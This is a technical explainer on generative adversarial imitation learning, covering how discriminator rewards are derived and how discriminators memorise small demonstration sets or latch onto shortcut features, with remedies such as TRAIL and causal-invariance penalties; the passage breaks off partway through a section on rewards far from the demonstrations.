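# Discriminator Overfitting and Unreliable Rewards in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning

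## How GAIL turns a classifier into a reward

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains an agent, such as a simulated robot, to behave like an expert, with only recordings of the expert as a guide. The reward comes from a classifier, so nobody has to write one for the task. The classifier learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns more reward for behaviour that the classifier rates as more likely to be the expert's. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, adapted this scheme from generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator trains against a classifier of real and generated pictures.

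GAIL usually learns from a few expert recordings. In their smallest experiments on simulated walking robots, Ho and Ermon used four recordings of about 50 time steps each. The reward learned from those roughly 200 data points must score every situation the agent encounters in training, most of which the expert never encountered. The central difficulty of the method is that its scores for those situations may be meaningless.

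### States, policies and occupancy measures

At each time step the agent observes a state s, such as a robot's joint angles and velocities, and takes an action a, such as a set of motor torques. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on s and a. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of state-action pairs the policy produces. In reinforcement learning, each pair also has a reward r(s,a). The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less.

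GAIL compares policies by where they spend their time. The occupancy measure of a policy is the distribution of state-action pairs that it visits, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards:

ρ_π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a | π)

The factor (1 − γ) makes the occupancy measure sum to one. Ho and Ermon leave it out, while Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) include it in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, but the choice makes no substantive difference. With it included, the expected return of π is the average of r(s,a) over ρ_π, divided by (1 − γ), so a policy's return depends on the policy only through its occupancy measure. The occupancy measure also determines the policy, because dividing ρ(s,a) by its sum over all actions in s gives π(a|s), the only policy with that occupancy measure. An agent whose occupancy measure equals the expert's,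 ρ_E, therefore follows the expert's policy in every state the expert visits.

### Why copying the actions fails

Behavioural cloning, the obvious way to imitate an expert, uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the expert's recorded action from each state. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, explains how this goes wrong. The policy makes small mistakes because the data are finite, the network is imperfect and the environment is partly random. A mistake takes the agent into a state slightly off the expert's path. The recordings contain few such states, so the agent is more likely to make another mistake and drift further. Researchers call the difference between the states in the training data and those the agent meets covariate shift, and they call the accumulation of mistakes compounding errors.

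*InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) illustrates the effect with an expert that traces three kinds of circle on a plane. A cloned policy starts along a circle and then drifts away from it, while GAIL keeps circling but merges the three kinds into one.

One remedy for compounding errors is DAgger, an algorithm that lets the agent act, has the expert label the states it reached with the correct actions, and retrains the agent. This requires an expert to be available throughout training. Another is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal and then trains a policy on it. Because such a reward ranks whole trajectories, errors do not compound in the same way, but many of these algorithms solve a complete reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the reward. GAIL also learns a reward, but it improves the reward and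 the policy together, one step at a time.

In the 2016 experiments, GAIL scored far higher than cloning on two simulated robots when both had four expert trajectories. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, cloning scored 51, GAIL 3,614 and the expert 3,571. On HalfCheetah, a planar running robot, cloning scored −494, GAIL 4,516 and the expert 4,463. Cloning came close to GAIL on Hopper only at 25 trajectories, when it scored 3,384. But GAIL did worse than cloning on Reacher, an arm that moves its tip to a target. With four trajectories, GAIL averaged −67, compared with −11 for cloning and −43 for a policy that acts at random. Reacher's episodes are short, which probably leaves cloning errors little time to build up. This does not explain why GAIL did worse than the random policy, and scores varied widely between runs.

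### One round of training

Let D(s,a) be the discriminator, a neural network that outputs the probability that a pair came from the expert. GAIL looks for the policy and discriminator that solve

min over π, max over D:  E_{ρ_E}[log D(s,a)] + E_{ρ_π}[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π)

E denotes an average over the distribution in the subscript, and H(π) is the policy's causal entropy, a measure of how random its actions are. Ho and Ermon set the entropy weight λ to zero on every task except Reacher. They also use the opposite labels, so their D is the probability that a pair came from the agent. Santana notes that most current software labels expert pairs 1.

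Each round of training starts by running the current policy in the environment for a number of episodes to collect a new batch of agent pairs. The recordings stay the same throughout training. In Ho and Ermon's walking tasks, each batch held 50,000 pairs, and training took 500 rounds, or 1,500 for the humanoid, the most complex robot.

The next step updates the discriminator using binary cross-entropy loss, which is −log D(s,a) for an expert pair and −log(1 − D(s,a)) for an agent pair. An expert pair with D = 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one with D = 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. A few gradient steps on this loss raise D on the expert pairs and lower it on the agent's latest pairs.

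GAIL then holds the discriminator fixed and uses its output as a reward, which in the original method is r(s,a) = −log(1 − D(s,a)). Image generation does not need this step, because the discriminator's gradient can pass back through the image to the generator. Li and colleagues point out that GAIL treats the environment as a black box through which no gradient passes. The policy can therefore learn only by trying actions and receiving rewards.

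The last step is reinforcement learning. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. Many later implementations use its successor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The updated policy then collects new data for the next round.

PPO and its predecessor are on-policy algorithms, so each update uses only data from the current policy. Off-policy algorithms also learn from a replay buffer of data from earlier versions of the policy. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to compare such choices in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* and found that the off-policy algorithms needed far less interaction with the environment. But if the discriminator also draws its agent pairs from the buffer, it compares the expert with a mixture of past policies, and the formulas below then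 hold for that mixture.

### What an ideal discriminator computes

Suppose the discriminator had unlimited capacity and unlimited data from both sides. At a single pair (s,a), the objective contributes

ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D)

With no limit on capacity, D can take any value at one pair without affecting the others, so it is enough to maximise this expression pair by pair. Its derivative is ρ_E/D − ρ_π/(1 − D). Setting that to zero gives

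D* = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π)

which is a maximum because the second derivative is negative. The logit z is the network's output before the sigmoid function squeezes it into a probability, and it equals log D − log(1 − D). Since 1 − D* = ρ_π/(ρ_E + ρ_π), the denominators cancel and

z* = log(ρ_E / ρ_π)

The logit of an ideal discriminator is the log of the expert's density divided by the agent's. It is positive in regions the expert visits more often, negative in regions the agent visits more often, and zero where both visit equally often. Computing the ratio this way doesn't require estimating either density.

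This result relies on expert and agent data carrying equal weight in the loss. Ho and Ermon average over each set separately, and Orsini and colleagues fill each batch with equal numbers of expert and agent pairs. If an implementation instead takes a single average over N expert pairs and M agent pairs, the optimal logit shifts by log(N/M). With 200 expert pairs and 50,000 agent pairs, the shift is −5.5, and D stays below one half unless the expert visits a pair more than 250 times as often as the agent does.

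When the agent matches the expert exactly, D* is one half everywhere. For this reason, *f-IRL* (2020), a paper on recovering reward functions, classes GAIL as a method that does not recover one.

### Three rewards and the divergences behind them

Chirra and colleagues divide adversarial imitation into estimating the density ratio and assigning a reward to each value of that ratio. Three reward assignments are common. The original GAIL reward is −log(1 − D). Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced AIRL in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and its reward, log D − log(1 − D), is the discriminator's logit. The third is log D.

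Papers disagree about the origin of log D as a reward. Orsini and colleagues call it a natural choice that they had not seen before, but Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, give it as GAIL's own reward, with D as the expert probability. The confusion probably comes from Ho and Ermon's reversed labels, which make D the agent probability. Their policy minimises the log of that probability, which is equivalent to maximising −log(1 − D) when D is the expert probability.

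Take a pair that the expert visits four times as often as the agent. Then D* = 4/5 and z* = log 4.

| Reward | As a function of z | Divergence minimised | Value where ρ_E = 4ρ_π | Value where ρ_E = ρ_π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | log(1 + eᶻ) | Jensen-Shannon | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| log D | −log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | no standard name | −0.22 | −0.69 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | z | reverse KL | 1.39 | 0 |

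The divergences follow from putting D* back into the formulas. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q), is the average of log(p/q) over p; it is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Under the logit reward the agent's average reward is the average of log(ρ_E/ρ_π) over ρ_π, which is −KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E). Raising it lowers the KL divergence in the direction that researchers call reverse. For the GAIL reward, let m be the even mixture (ρ_E + ρ_π)/2. With D* in place, the two expectations in the GAIL objective add up to

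KL(ρ_E‖m) + KL(ρ_π‖m) − 2 log 2

and the two KL terms together are the Jensen-Shannon divergence as Ho and Ermon define it (textbooks usually halve it). Strictly, the discriminator stays fixed during a policy update while the true divergence moves with π, so the reward and the divergence agree only for small steps. Orsini and colleagues add the condition that all episodes have the same length.

That condition matters because the rewards differ in sign. The GAIL reward is always positive, so an agent can collect more of it by making the episode last. The log D reward is always negative, so an agent can lose less by ending the episode early. In tasks where longer episodes go with better behaviour, such as walking without a fall, Orsini and colleagues found that the GAIL reward did much better than the others, but this advantage disappeared when they corrected for episode length. With the correction,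 the logit reward did best on demonstrations from trained agents, and the GAIL reward did best on demonstrations from people. Chirra and colleagues saw the sign effect again in 2025. The logit reward was slightly better than GAIL's on simulated robots but poor on small arcade games, where they suspect that mostly negative rewards taught agents to end the game. They also had a language model propose some 200 new reward formulas. The best one does not correspond to any valid divergence of this family, and it scored 12.5% higher than GAIL on the game used for the search.

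Divergences also help explain why GAIL outperforms cloning. Cloning minimises a forward KL divergence, with the expert's distribution first, but only between actions in states the expert visited. Adversarial methods match the states as well. To find out which difference matters, Ghasemipour and colleagues built a variant, FAIRL, whose reward −z·eᶻ minimises the forward KL divergence over whole state-action pairs. With four trajectories on HalfCheetah, cloning scored −62, AIRL 8,043 and FAIRL 7,924. Changing the direction of the divergence made little difference, so the improvement over cloning comes from matching states. The test used three random seeds per method. In practice, both Orsini and colleagues and Chirra and colleagues found FAIRL's reward much worse than the alternatives, and both suspect its exponential term is the cause.

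### The expert and the sample of the expert

Every formula above contains ρ_E, the expert's true occupancy measure, which is unknown in practice. We therefore replace the average over ρ_E with an average over n recorded state-action pairs. We write ρ̂_E for the distribution that puts probability 1/n on each recorded pair and zero on everything else.

While deriving GAIL, Ho and Ermon showed that inverse reinforcement learning with no restriction on the reward leads to a policy that matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly. With a finite sample in a large environment, though, most of the expert's occupancy values are zero, so exact matching would prevent the agent from visiting any state-action pair missing from the recordings. They therefore replaced exact matching with a smoother penalty, the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

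The smoother penalty does not solve the problem by itself. In a continuous space, a policy that spreads its visits smoothly has practically no chance of landing exactly on a recorded pair. With ρ̂_E in the formula for D*, the ideal discriminator therefore outputs 1 on the n recorded pairs and 0 on every pair the agent visits. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is then at its maximum, 2 log 2, for every such policy, including the expert's own if it also spreads its visits smoothly. The GAIL reward is zero on all of the agent's data, and the logit reward is minus infinity. At pairs that appear in neither data set, the formula gives 0/0, and the training loss does not constrain D.

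Real discriminators usually avoid this problem because their limited size and training lead them to give similar outputs to similar inputs, so a recorded pair also raises the scores of similar pairs. GAIL's useful signal therefore depends on the discriminator not reaching the optimum of its loss on the finite sample. A network that memorises the recordings gets closer to that optimum, which makes its reward more uniform everywhere the agent goes.

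## How the discriminator memorises a finite set of demonstrations

In a continuous space, an ideal discriminator trained on a finite sample gives the agent a constant reward, because the agent never exactly reproduces a recorded state-action pair. In a discrete space, the agent can reproduce recorded pairs, and the reward is then more harmful than a constant one because it draws the agent away from the expert's behaviour and towards the particular pairs in the sample.

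### A worked example with 100 cells

Suppose the state-action space consists of 100 cells and the expert visits all cells equally often, so ρ_E is 0.01 in every cell. We record ten of the expert's state-action pairs, drawn independently, and they fall in ten different cells (the chance of this is 63%). The empirical distribution ρ̂_E is 0.1 in those ten cells and 0 in the other ninety. Suppose also that the agent already imitates the expert perfectly, so ρ_π is 0.01 in every cell.

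A discriminator with unlimited capacity maximises its objective separately in each cell, using ρ̂_E in place of ρ_E. It outputs 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01) = 0.91 in a recorded cell and 0/(0 + 0.01) = 0 in every other cell.

| Expert data | D in the 10 recorded cells | D in the other 90 | GAIL reward in the 10 | GAIL reward in the 90 | Agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
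| Ten pairs | 0.91 | 0 | 2.40 | 0 | 0.24 |

With the reward −log(1 − D), a perfect imitator should receive log 2 ≈ 0.69 at every step. This one receives 2.40 on a tenth of its steps and 0 on the rest, an average of 0.24. The other two common rewards, log D and the logit, are minus infinity in the ninety cells that don't appear in the demonstrations.

The difference in reward between cells matters more than the low average, because the expert visits all 100 cells equally often and the reward should be the same in each. The agent maximises this reward by spending all its time in the ten recorded cells. If it spreads itself evenly over them, ρ_π rises to 0.1 there, the next discriminator update lowers D to 0.5, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence from ρ̂_E falls to zero. The divergence was 1.05 for the perfect imitator, out of a maximum of 1.39. An agent that copies the sample therefore does better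 on GAIL's objective than one that copies the expert. A real robot can't jump between recorded states at will, so it would only get as close to them as physics allows.

More demonstrations solve the problem in this example. With 1,000 recorded pairs, each cell holds about ten, and in roughly two thirds of the cells D lies between 0.41 and 0.57. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If a state-action pair consists of 20 numbers, each divided into ten bins, there are 10²⁰ cells, and hardly any will ever hold two recorded pairs.

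*Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh, 2019) proves for image generators that in a continuous space the best discriminator separates two finite samples perfectly, even when both come from the same distribution. In a test on two Gaussian distributions, a network with two hidden layers of 64 units overfitted a small sample and also a larger one that was big enough to characterise both distributions.

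The limited capacity of real networks may not prevent memorisation. Thanh-Tung and colleagues also consider a weaker kind of separation, in which D only has to be slightly above one half on every real point and slightly below it on every generated point. They show that a network with one hidden layer can do this with a number of parameters proportional to the number of points times the number of inputs. For typical image data sets, that is about the size of the discriminators people use. A set of a few hundred demonstrated pairs is much smaller, so it should be easier to isolate.

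### The held-out gap

A researcher can test for memorisation by recording more pairs from the same expert, keeping them out of training, and comparing their scores with those of the training demonstrations. In the 100-cell example, D averages 0.91 on the training pairs but 0.09 on new pairs, because a new pair has a one in ten chance of falling in a recorded cell. The difference between these averages, the held-out gap, is 0.82. It would be zero for an unrestricted discriminator trained on unlimited expert data.

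*Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* (2023) gives the same definition for image generators, as the average of D, or of log D, on training data minus its average on test data. The size of this gap depends on how confident the discriminator is, so a small gap early in training may only mean that the discriminator has learned little so far. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, correct for this by dividing by the difference between real and generated data:

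r_v = (average on training data − average on held-out data) / (average on training data − average on generated data)

An r_v of 0 means no overfitting, and an r_v of 1 means the discriminator scores new real data the same as generated data. In the 100-cell example, with D as the score, r_v is 1 because held-out pairs and the agent's pairs both average 0.09, so the discriminator would reject a new demonstration from the expert.

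Karras and colleagues preferred a second measure that needs no held-out data, based on the share of training images with a positive logit. This measure works less well for imitation because a beginner agent is easy to tell from an expert, so even a discriminator that has not overfit will give nearly every demonstration a positive logit.

Few imitation papers measure the gap, and their results differ widely. In *DiffAIL*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a GAIL discriminator on four trajectories from simulated walking robots and tested it on 36 others from the same trained policy. The discriminator gave 82% to 91% of the held-out pairs a score of 0.5 or above, depending on the robot. This looks like mild overfitting, and Wang and colleagues suggest that one reason is the close resemblance between trajectories from a single trained policy. But the test is also lenient, since a discriminator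 that output 0.6 for every input would reach 100%, and the comparison includes no scores for the agent's data.

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, found a much larger problem when the discriminator received camera images. A simulated arm had to lift a banana-shaped object, and a trained policy supplied 50 demonstrations. Throughout training, the GAIL discriminator classified the training demonstrations as expert, but it classified a shrinking share of held-out demonstrations as expert, even though the training images were randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured. The two studies differ in task, algorithm and number of demonstrations, so the difference may not be due to images alone.

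Image generators have the same problem even with far more data. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), discriminators trained on ImageNet, which has about a million images, classified over 98% of their training images correctly but only 50% to 55% of validation images, whatever the regularisation. Karras and colleagues trained on subsets of a face data set and found that image quality improved at first and then got worse, sooner when there were fewer images. The decline began at about the point where the discriminator's scores for real and generated images stopped overlapping. They then randomly distorted every image the discriminator received, real or generated, and reported that overfitting no longer occurred. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, repeats that conclusion. However, *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for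 GAN Training* (2021) found that a discriminator trained on 1,000 faces with this method still did poorly on validation images, and that building the discriminator on features from pretrained networks narrowed the gap. A memorising discriminator does not always produce a generator that copies. The images generated in the 2018 paper looked clearly different from their nearest training images. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022) also found that augmentation, which restrains the discriminator, did not reduce copying by the generator.

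### What makes memorisation worse in imitation

GAIL reuses the demonstrations in every round, so the discriminator processes them far more often than any of the agent's data. Ho and Ermon's smallest experiments used the same 200 expert pairs in all 500 rounds, with 50,000 new agent pairs in each round. If the discriminator goes through each agent batch once and receives equal numbers of expert and agent pairs, it processes each expert pair 250 times per round, or 125,000 times in total, but each agent pair only once. Anything distinctive about those 200 pairs, relevant or not, therefore has many chances to influence the weights.

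High-dimensional inputs make it easier for the discriminator to find distinctive features in the demonstrations. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, note that an Atari game screen has 28,224 inputs after standard preprocessing, compared with 376 for the simulated humanoid. They trained AIRL on eight demonstrations per game. In the racing game Enduro, their first version scored zero, the same as random play. They suspected overfitting and tested for it by checking whether the discriminator misclassified more than half of unseen expert samples.

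To remedy this, they trained the discriminator on a larger data set that included the agent's last several batches. The agent then scored some points in Enduro, though far fewer than the expert's 400 or more, and did about as well as the expert in a simpler game, Catcher. They enlarged the data set by running several policy updates for each discriminator update, so part of the gain may come from training the discriminator less often. Compressing the screen into a few numbers before passing it to the discriminator made no difference in Catcher, perhaps because the images were already simple.

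The agent's own progress also contributes. Divide each input into a part u that matters for the task, such as the position of the gripper relative to the object, and a part v that does not, such as the background. The ideal logit is then a sum of two terms:

z* = log[ρ_E(u)/ρ_π(u)] + log[ρ_E(v|u)/ρ_π(v|u)]

At the start of training the agent moves at random and the first term is large. As the agent improves, the first term shrinks towards zero, and any difference the discriminator can still find must come from v. The loss still trains the discriminator to find a difference, because it labels all of the agent's data as non-expert, however good the behaviour. Xu and Denil make this argument for imitation, and Thanh-Tung and colleagues describe good generated images as mislabelled examples to which the discriminator overfits. The agent's reward can therefore depend less on its behaviour as that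 behaviour improves.

### Shortcut features are a different problem

The second term of that sum can be large for two reasons. If v has the same distribution for expert and agent, the term would be zero with unlimited data, and it becomes large only because the discriminator memorises the particular values of v in the finite demonstrations. More demonstrations would reduce it. If the distribution of v differs between expert and agent, the term stays large however many demonstrations there are, and v is a shortcut feature. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a shortcut more generally as a model basing its decisions on a spurious correlation instead of relevant features.

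Suppose the expert's robot has a light gripper and the agent's has a dark one. A discriminator could tell them apart perfectly by colour alone, and adding more demonstrations with the light gripper would not prevent this. Artefacts in motion-capture recordings can provide a similar shortcut. Comparing scores on training and held-out demonstrations does not reveal the shortcut, because both sets show the light gripper and receive the same high score. Detecting it requires changing the suspected feature, such as the gripper's colour, without changing the behaviour, and checking whether the score changes.

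The learning algorithm's settings can also create shortcuts for the discriminator. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL on a robotic version of the tabletop game Klask, in which each player moves a peg with a magnet under the board. The expert's speed commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second in each direction, but the agent could command up to 1.0, and it used exactly that limit on 99.65% of steps. A discriminator could therefore distinguish nearly all the agent's data from the expert's by the size of the command alone.

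The agent played poorly, and Sohm and colleagues say they can't tell whether this shortcut was responsible. When they varied the distance between peg and ball and held all other inputs fixed, the logit always fell as the distance grew, but only from 0.09 to 0.00. So the discriminator had learned something relevant about the game but gave it very little weight. Yet if it had made full use of the speed difference, it should have been almost perfectly accurate, and it was right only 55% to 60% of the time, possibly because they stopped updating it whenever its accuracy on the agent's data passed 75%. A simple way to test whether the shortcut caused the poor play would be to give the agent and the demonstrators the same speed limit.

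### What the discriminator memorised in TRAIL

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, by Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), is the most detailed study of this failure and introduces a method called TRAIL. They used two simulated robot arms and recorded 100 human demonstrations for each task. The discriminator received single camera frames, without the actions. The agent learned with an off-policy algorithm, and its replay buffer held the demonstrations as well as its own experience. Agents scored one point for every step in which the task was complete, up to 200 per episode.

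GAIL did reasonably well at one task, lifting a red block. Every version of GAIL, including those with extra regularisation, did worse when the scene also contained a blue and a green block that had nothing to do with the task. Behavioural cloning did about as well as before, because it has no discriminator that could use the extra blocks to tell expert from agent.

Żołna and colleagues found that the discriminator had reached perfect accuracy by memorising the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations. The agent could not control where the blocks started, and its episodes began with them in other positions. However well it lifted the red block, the frame still showed a blue and a green block in positions that no demonstration contained. This problem has no close equivalent in image generation, where the generator controls every pixel and could in principle remove any difference.

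Two further experiments support this diagnosis. In the first, they recorded 25 additional demonstrations and scored them throughout training. The training demonstrations' scores approached 1, while the held-out ones fell below 0.5, so the discriminator classified new human demonstrations as the agent's. In the second, they started the agent's training episodes with block positions taken from the demonstrations, so the discriminator could not use those positions to tell the agent's episodes from the demonstrations. GAIL did much better, even though the final evaluation used ordinary random positions. The second experiment is stronger evidence because it changed only the suspected feature.

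They also tested what an agent can learn from a completely overfitted discriminator by replacing the discriminator with a fixed rule, or "oracle", that gave a reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every agent frame. On the plain lifting task, the agent still reached about half of TRAIL's score, because the replay buffer contained the demonstrations and the algorithm could still learn that the expert's states were valuable. With the extra blocks, the agent scored less than 5 out of 200. A moderate score on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator's rewards for the agent's own frames were informative.

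### Stopping the agent early

Their first remedy, actor early stopping, addresses the problem of the improving agent by ending the agent's episode before much successful behaviour enters its data. Frames that show a completed task then remain far more common in the demonstrations than in the agent's data, so the discriminator can keep using task completion to recognise the expert. The episode restarts when the discriminator's score has stayed above the median for the episode so far for ten consecutive steps.

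GAIL with this rule reached human performance on three tasks with one of the arms. Stopping after a fixed number of steps could also work very well, but the best number differed between tasks and the results were sensitive to it. Stopping according to the true task reward worked best, which confirms that successful agent data are part of the problem. A real application would not have that reward.

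Early stopping also changes what GAIL optimises. The agent's data no longer follow its own occupancy measure, so the discriminator no longer estimates the ratio between the expert's visits and the agent's. This hardly matters for a task with a clear end point, where the aim is to complete it. Early stopping would be harder to justify for an agent that is supposed to match how often the expert takes each action.

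Early stopping was also insufficient by itself. GAIL with early stopping scored about 30 on the lifting task with extra blocks. The blocks' positions are visible from the first frame, so ending the episode sooner does not hide them.

### Why generic regularisation fell short

The usual response to overfitting is to add variety to the data or limit the network. Żołna and colleagues randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of the images, cropped and rotated them, and added noise. The best average scores within the first 12 hours of training were approximately as follows.

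| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 115 |
| Lift | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lift with extra blocks | GAIL with early stopping | 30 | 5 |
| Lift with extra blocks | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

Augmentation helped GAIL on both tasks, but it still failed when there were extra blocks. A brighter or slightly rotated image still shows roughly where the blue block is in relation to the others. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the network's output can change with its input, did slightly better than plain GAIL but also failed with the extra blocks.

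Żołna and colleagues give a general reason why restricting the discriminator may not stop it from using irrelevant features. To reward an agent for lifting the red block, the discriminator must be able to locate blocks in an image, so a restriction that hid the blue block's position from it would hide the red block's as well. Nothing in the demonstrations shows which block is relevant, so that information has to come from somewhere else. They add that strong regularisation could even make things worse if the irrelevant feature is easier to learn, because the network would then keep that feature and lose the relevant one.

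The argument about guarantees is convincing, but one of their results shows that generic limits can help in practice. They gave the discriminator fixed features from a convolutional network with random weights and trained only a tiny network on top. With early stopping, this did better than behavioural cloning on the task with extra blocks, but it did not match TRAIL and still overfitted at times. Random features presumably make exact positions harder to recover but do not hide them completely.

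### Constraining sets

TRAIL supplies the missing information with two additional sets of images, one from the expert's episodes and one from the agent's. The images should show no behaviour relevant to the task, so that the two sets differ only in irrelevant features. Żołna and colleagues used the first ten frames of every episode, a second or less of robot time. Neither the expert nor the agent has started to lift anything by then, but the blocks are already in place.

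Let G be the usual discriminator objective, computed on a batch of expert frames and a batch of agent frames. TRAIL's discriminator maximises

G(ordinary frames) − 1[accuracy on the constraining sets ≥ ½] · G(constraining frames)

where the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In each update, the method first measures how accurately the discriminator separates the two constraining sets. If the accuracy is at least one half, the second term reverses the normal training signal for those frames, and the discriminator unlearns whatever it was using to separate them. If the accuracy is below one half, the term switches off. Without the switch, the discriminator would go on to learn the opposite labels, which would require it to keep track of the same irrelevant features.

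The blocks mostly stay where they are until the robot touches them, so a discriminator that can no longer use their positions in the first ten frames should have difficulty using them later in the episode. As expected, TRAIL gave held-out demonstrations nearly the same scores as the training demonstrations throughout. TRAIL also reached expert-level performance on four manipulation tasks that had no deliberately added distractions. GAIL with early stopping scored lower on all four and failed completely at the one that required the arm to insert a block. The two methods differ only in the constraining sets, so the comparison isolates their effect.

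The same method worked on a true shortcut feature. When the expert's gripper had a different colour from the agent's, GAIL with early stopping got worse at lifting, while TRAIL did better than the human demonstrators. A harder test combined the new colour with the extra blocks. In this test, constraining sets collected by a robot moving at random in both environments worked about as well as sets of early frames. TRAIL with either kind of set clearly beat GAIL, which failed to learn the task.

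Without augmentation, constraining sets helped little. TRAIL scored about 10 with the extra blocks, hardly better than GAIL. The likely reason is that the constraining sets are also finite, so a large network can memorise those particular early frames as exceptions and still recognise the later frames of the same demonstrations. Constraining sets indicate which features the discriminator should ignore, but augmentation seems necessary for it to ignore them in other frames.

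Żołna and colleagues conclude that TRAIL can be used without knowing which features might be irrelevant, but it does assume that the chosen frames contain nothing relevant. Using one to 20 early frames worked well on two tasks. Performance gradually declined beyond that, presumably because later frames begin to show purposeful movement. The method also offers little protection against a distraction that appears only halfway through an episode, and Żołna and colleagues acknowledge that suitable sets may be impossible to build when irrelevant features shift over time. All the experiments were in simulation.

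### Causal invariance as a regulariser

Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, tried to do without hand-picked frames. They start from a familiar failure of image classifiers, which learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them and then fail on a cow photographed elsewhere. An animal's shape has the same relation to its label in every collection of photographs, while the background's relation to the label varies. A learner trained on data from several settings can look for features whose relation to the label stays the same across all of them.

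Their method adds a penalty called IRMv1, from earlier work on invariant risk minimisation, to the discriminator's loss L:

L + λ · (∂L/∂w at w = 1)²

Here w is a number that multiplies every logit. The derivative measures whether making the discriminator more or less confident would reduce its loss in a given setting. If a feature relates to the label in the same way everywhere, one level of confidence is best in every setting, so the penalty can be zero in all of them at once. Ovinnikov and Buhmann take the settings from demonstrations by varied experts or from a replay buffer of data from many past policies. They state that the method does not require knowing which data came from which setting. This is doubtful, because on pooled data the penalty is zero for any discriminator with the best overall level of confidence, including one that relies on a shortcut.

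The penalty may still help for a simpler reason. Suppose the discriminator separates the two data sets perfectly, with logits of size z on the correct side. The derivative has size z/(1 + eᶻ), which is zero at z = 0, peaks at 0.28 when z is about 1.3, and falls back towards zero as z grows. With λ = 50, the value used in their robot experiments, the total loss has a local minimum near z = 0.02, where D is about 0.505, and a high barrier beyond it. A discriminator that starts out uncertain will therefore tend to stay uncertain, whichever features it uses, while one that is already very confident incurs almost no penalty. So the method can limit confidence in general, but it would not undo memorisation that had already gone far.

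The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. On four simulated robots with ten demonstrations each, the penalty raised the average score of both GAIL and AIRL in all 16 comparisons. With an off-policy algorithm, GAIL's score rose from 2,163 to 4,291 on Ant, a four-legged robot, and from 942 to 2,353 on HalfCheetah, where the expert scored 9,019. The penalty also beat a gradient penalty, a more common way to regularise discriminators, in 15 of the 16. Many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

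The results on a simple navigation task were much weaker. Ovinnikov and Buhmann tested four strengths of the penalty with four different numbers of discriminator updates per round, for both GAIL and AIRL. The penalised version did better than the unpenalised one in only 16 of the 32 comparisons, as expected if the penalty had no effect, although they report a consistent benefit. GAIL with two updates per round did better without the penalty than with any of the four strengths. They did not score held-out demonstrations in either set of experiments, so whether the penalty reduces memorisation is untested.

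In a follow-up, *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) made the settings explicit by grouping the demonstrations by expert. Experts have personal habits, and if all their data carry the same label, the learned reward can include those habits as if they were part of the task. Comparing experts can reveal which features are habits. This requires several experts with recognisable differences, so it helps little when the only demonstrations are a handful of trajectories from one expert.

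## What reward the discriminator gives away from the demonstrations

Most state-action pairs the agent tries lie far from any demonstration, especially early in training. The reward there depends on the discriminator's logit z and on the formula that converts z into a reward, and either can leave the agent without guidance.

### Three regions of the state-action space

For an expert pair, the binary cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the logit. Its slope is −(1 − D), so a gradient step raises z in proportion to 1 − D. For an agent pair, the loss is log(1 + eᶻ), with slope D, so a step lowers z in proportion to D.

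Expert data push the logit up in the demonstrated region, which consists of the recorded pairs and whatever the network treats as similar to them. If the agent rarely goes there, few agent data push the logit back down, and D rises towards 1. If the agent goes there as often as the expert, the upward and downward pushes balance at D = ½.

In the agent-only region, where the agent goes but no demonstration does, only the downward force acts, so D falls towards 0. If the demonstrations contain neither falls nor recoveries from stumbles, a sensible recovery gets the same label as a fall. The force weakens as D shrinks. If the logit at a single pair started at 0 and could move freely, it would need about 50 times as many updates to reach −6 as to reach −2, and about 400 times as many to reach −12 as to reach −6. Real networks can reach these values faster because growing weights move many logits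 at once.

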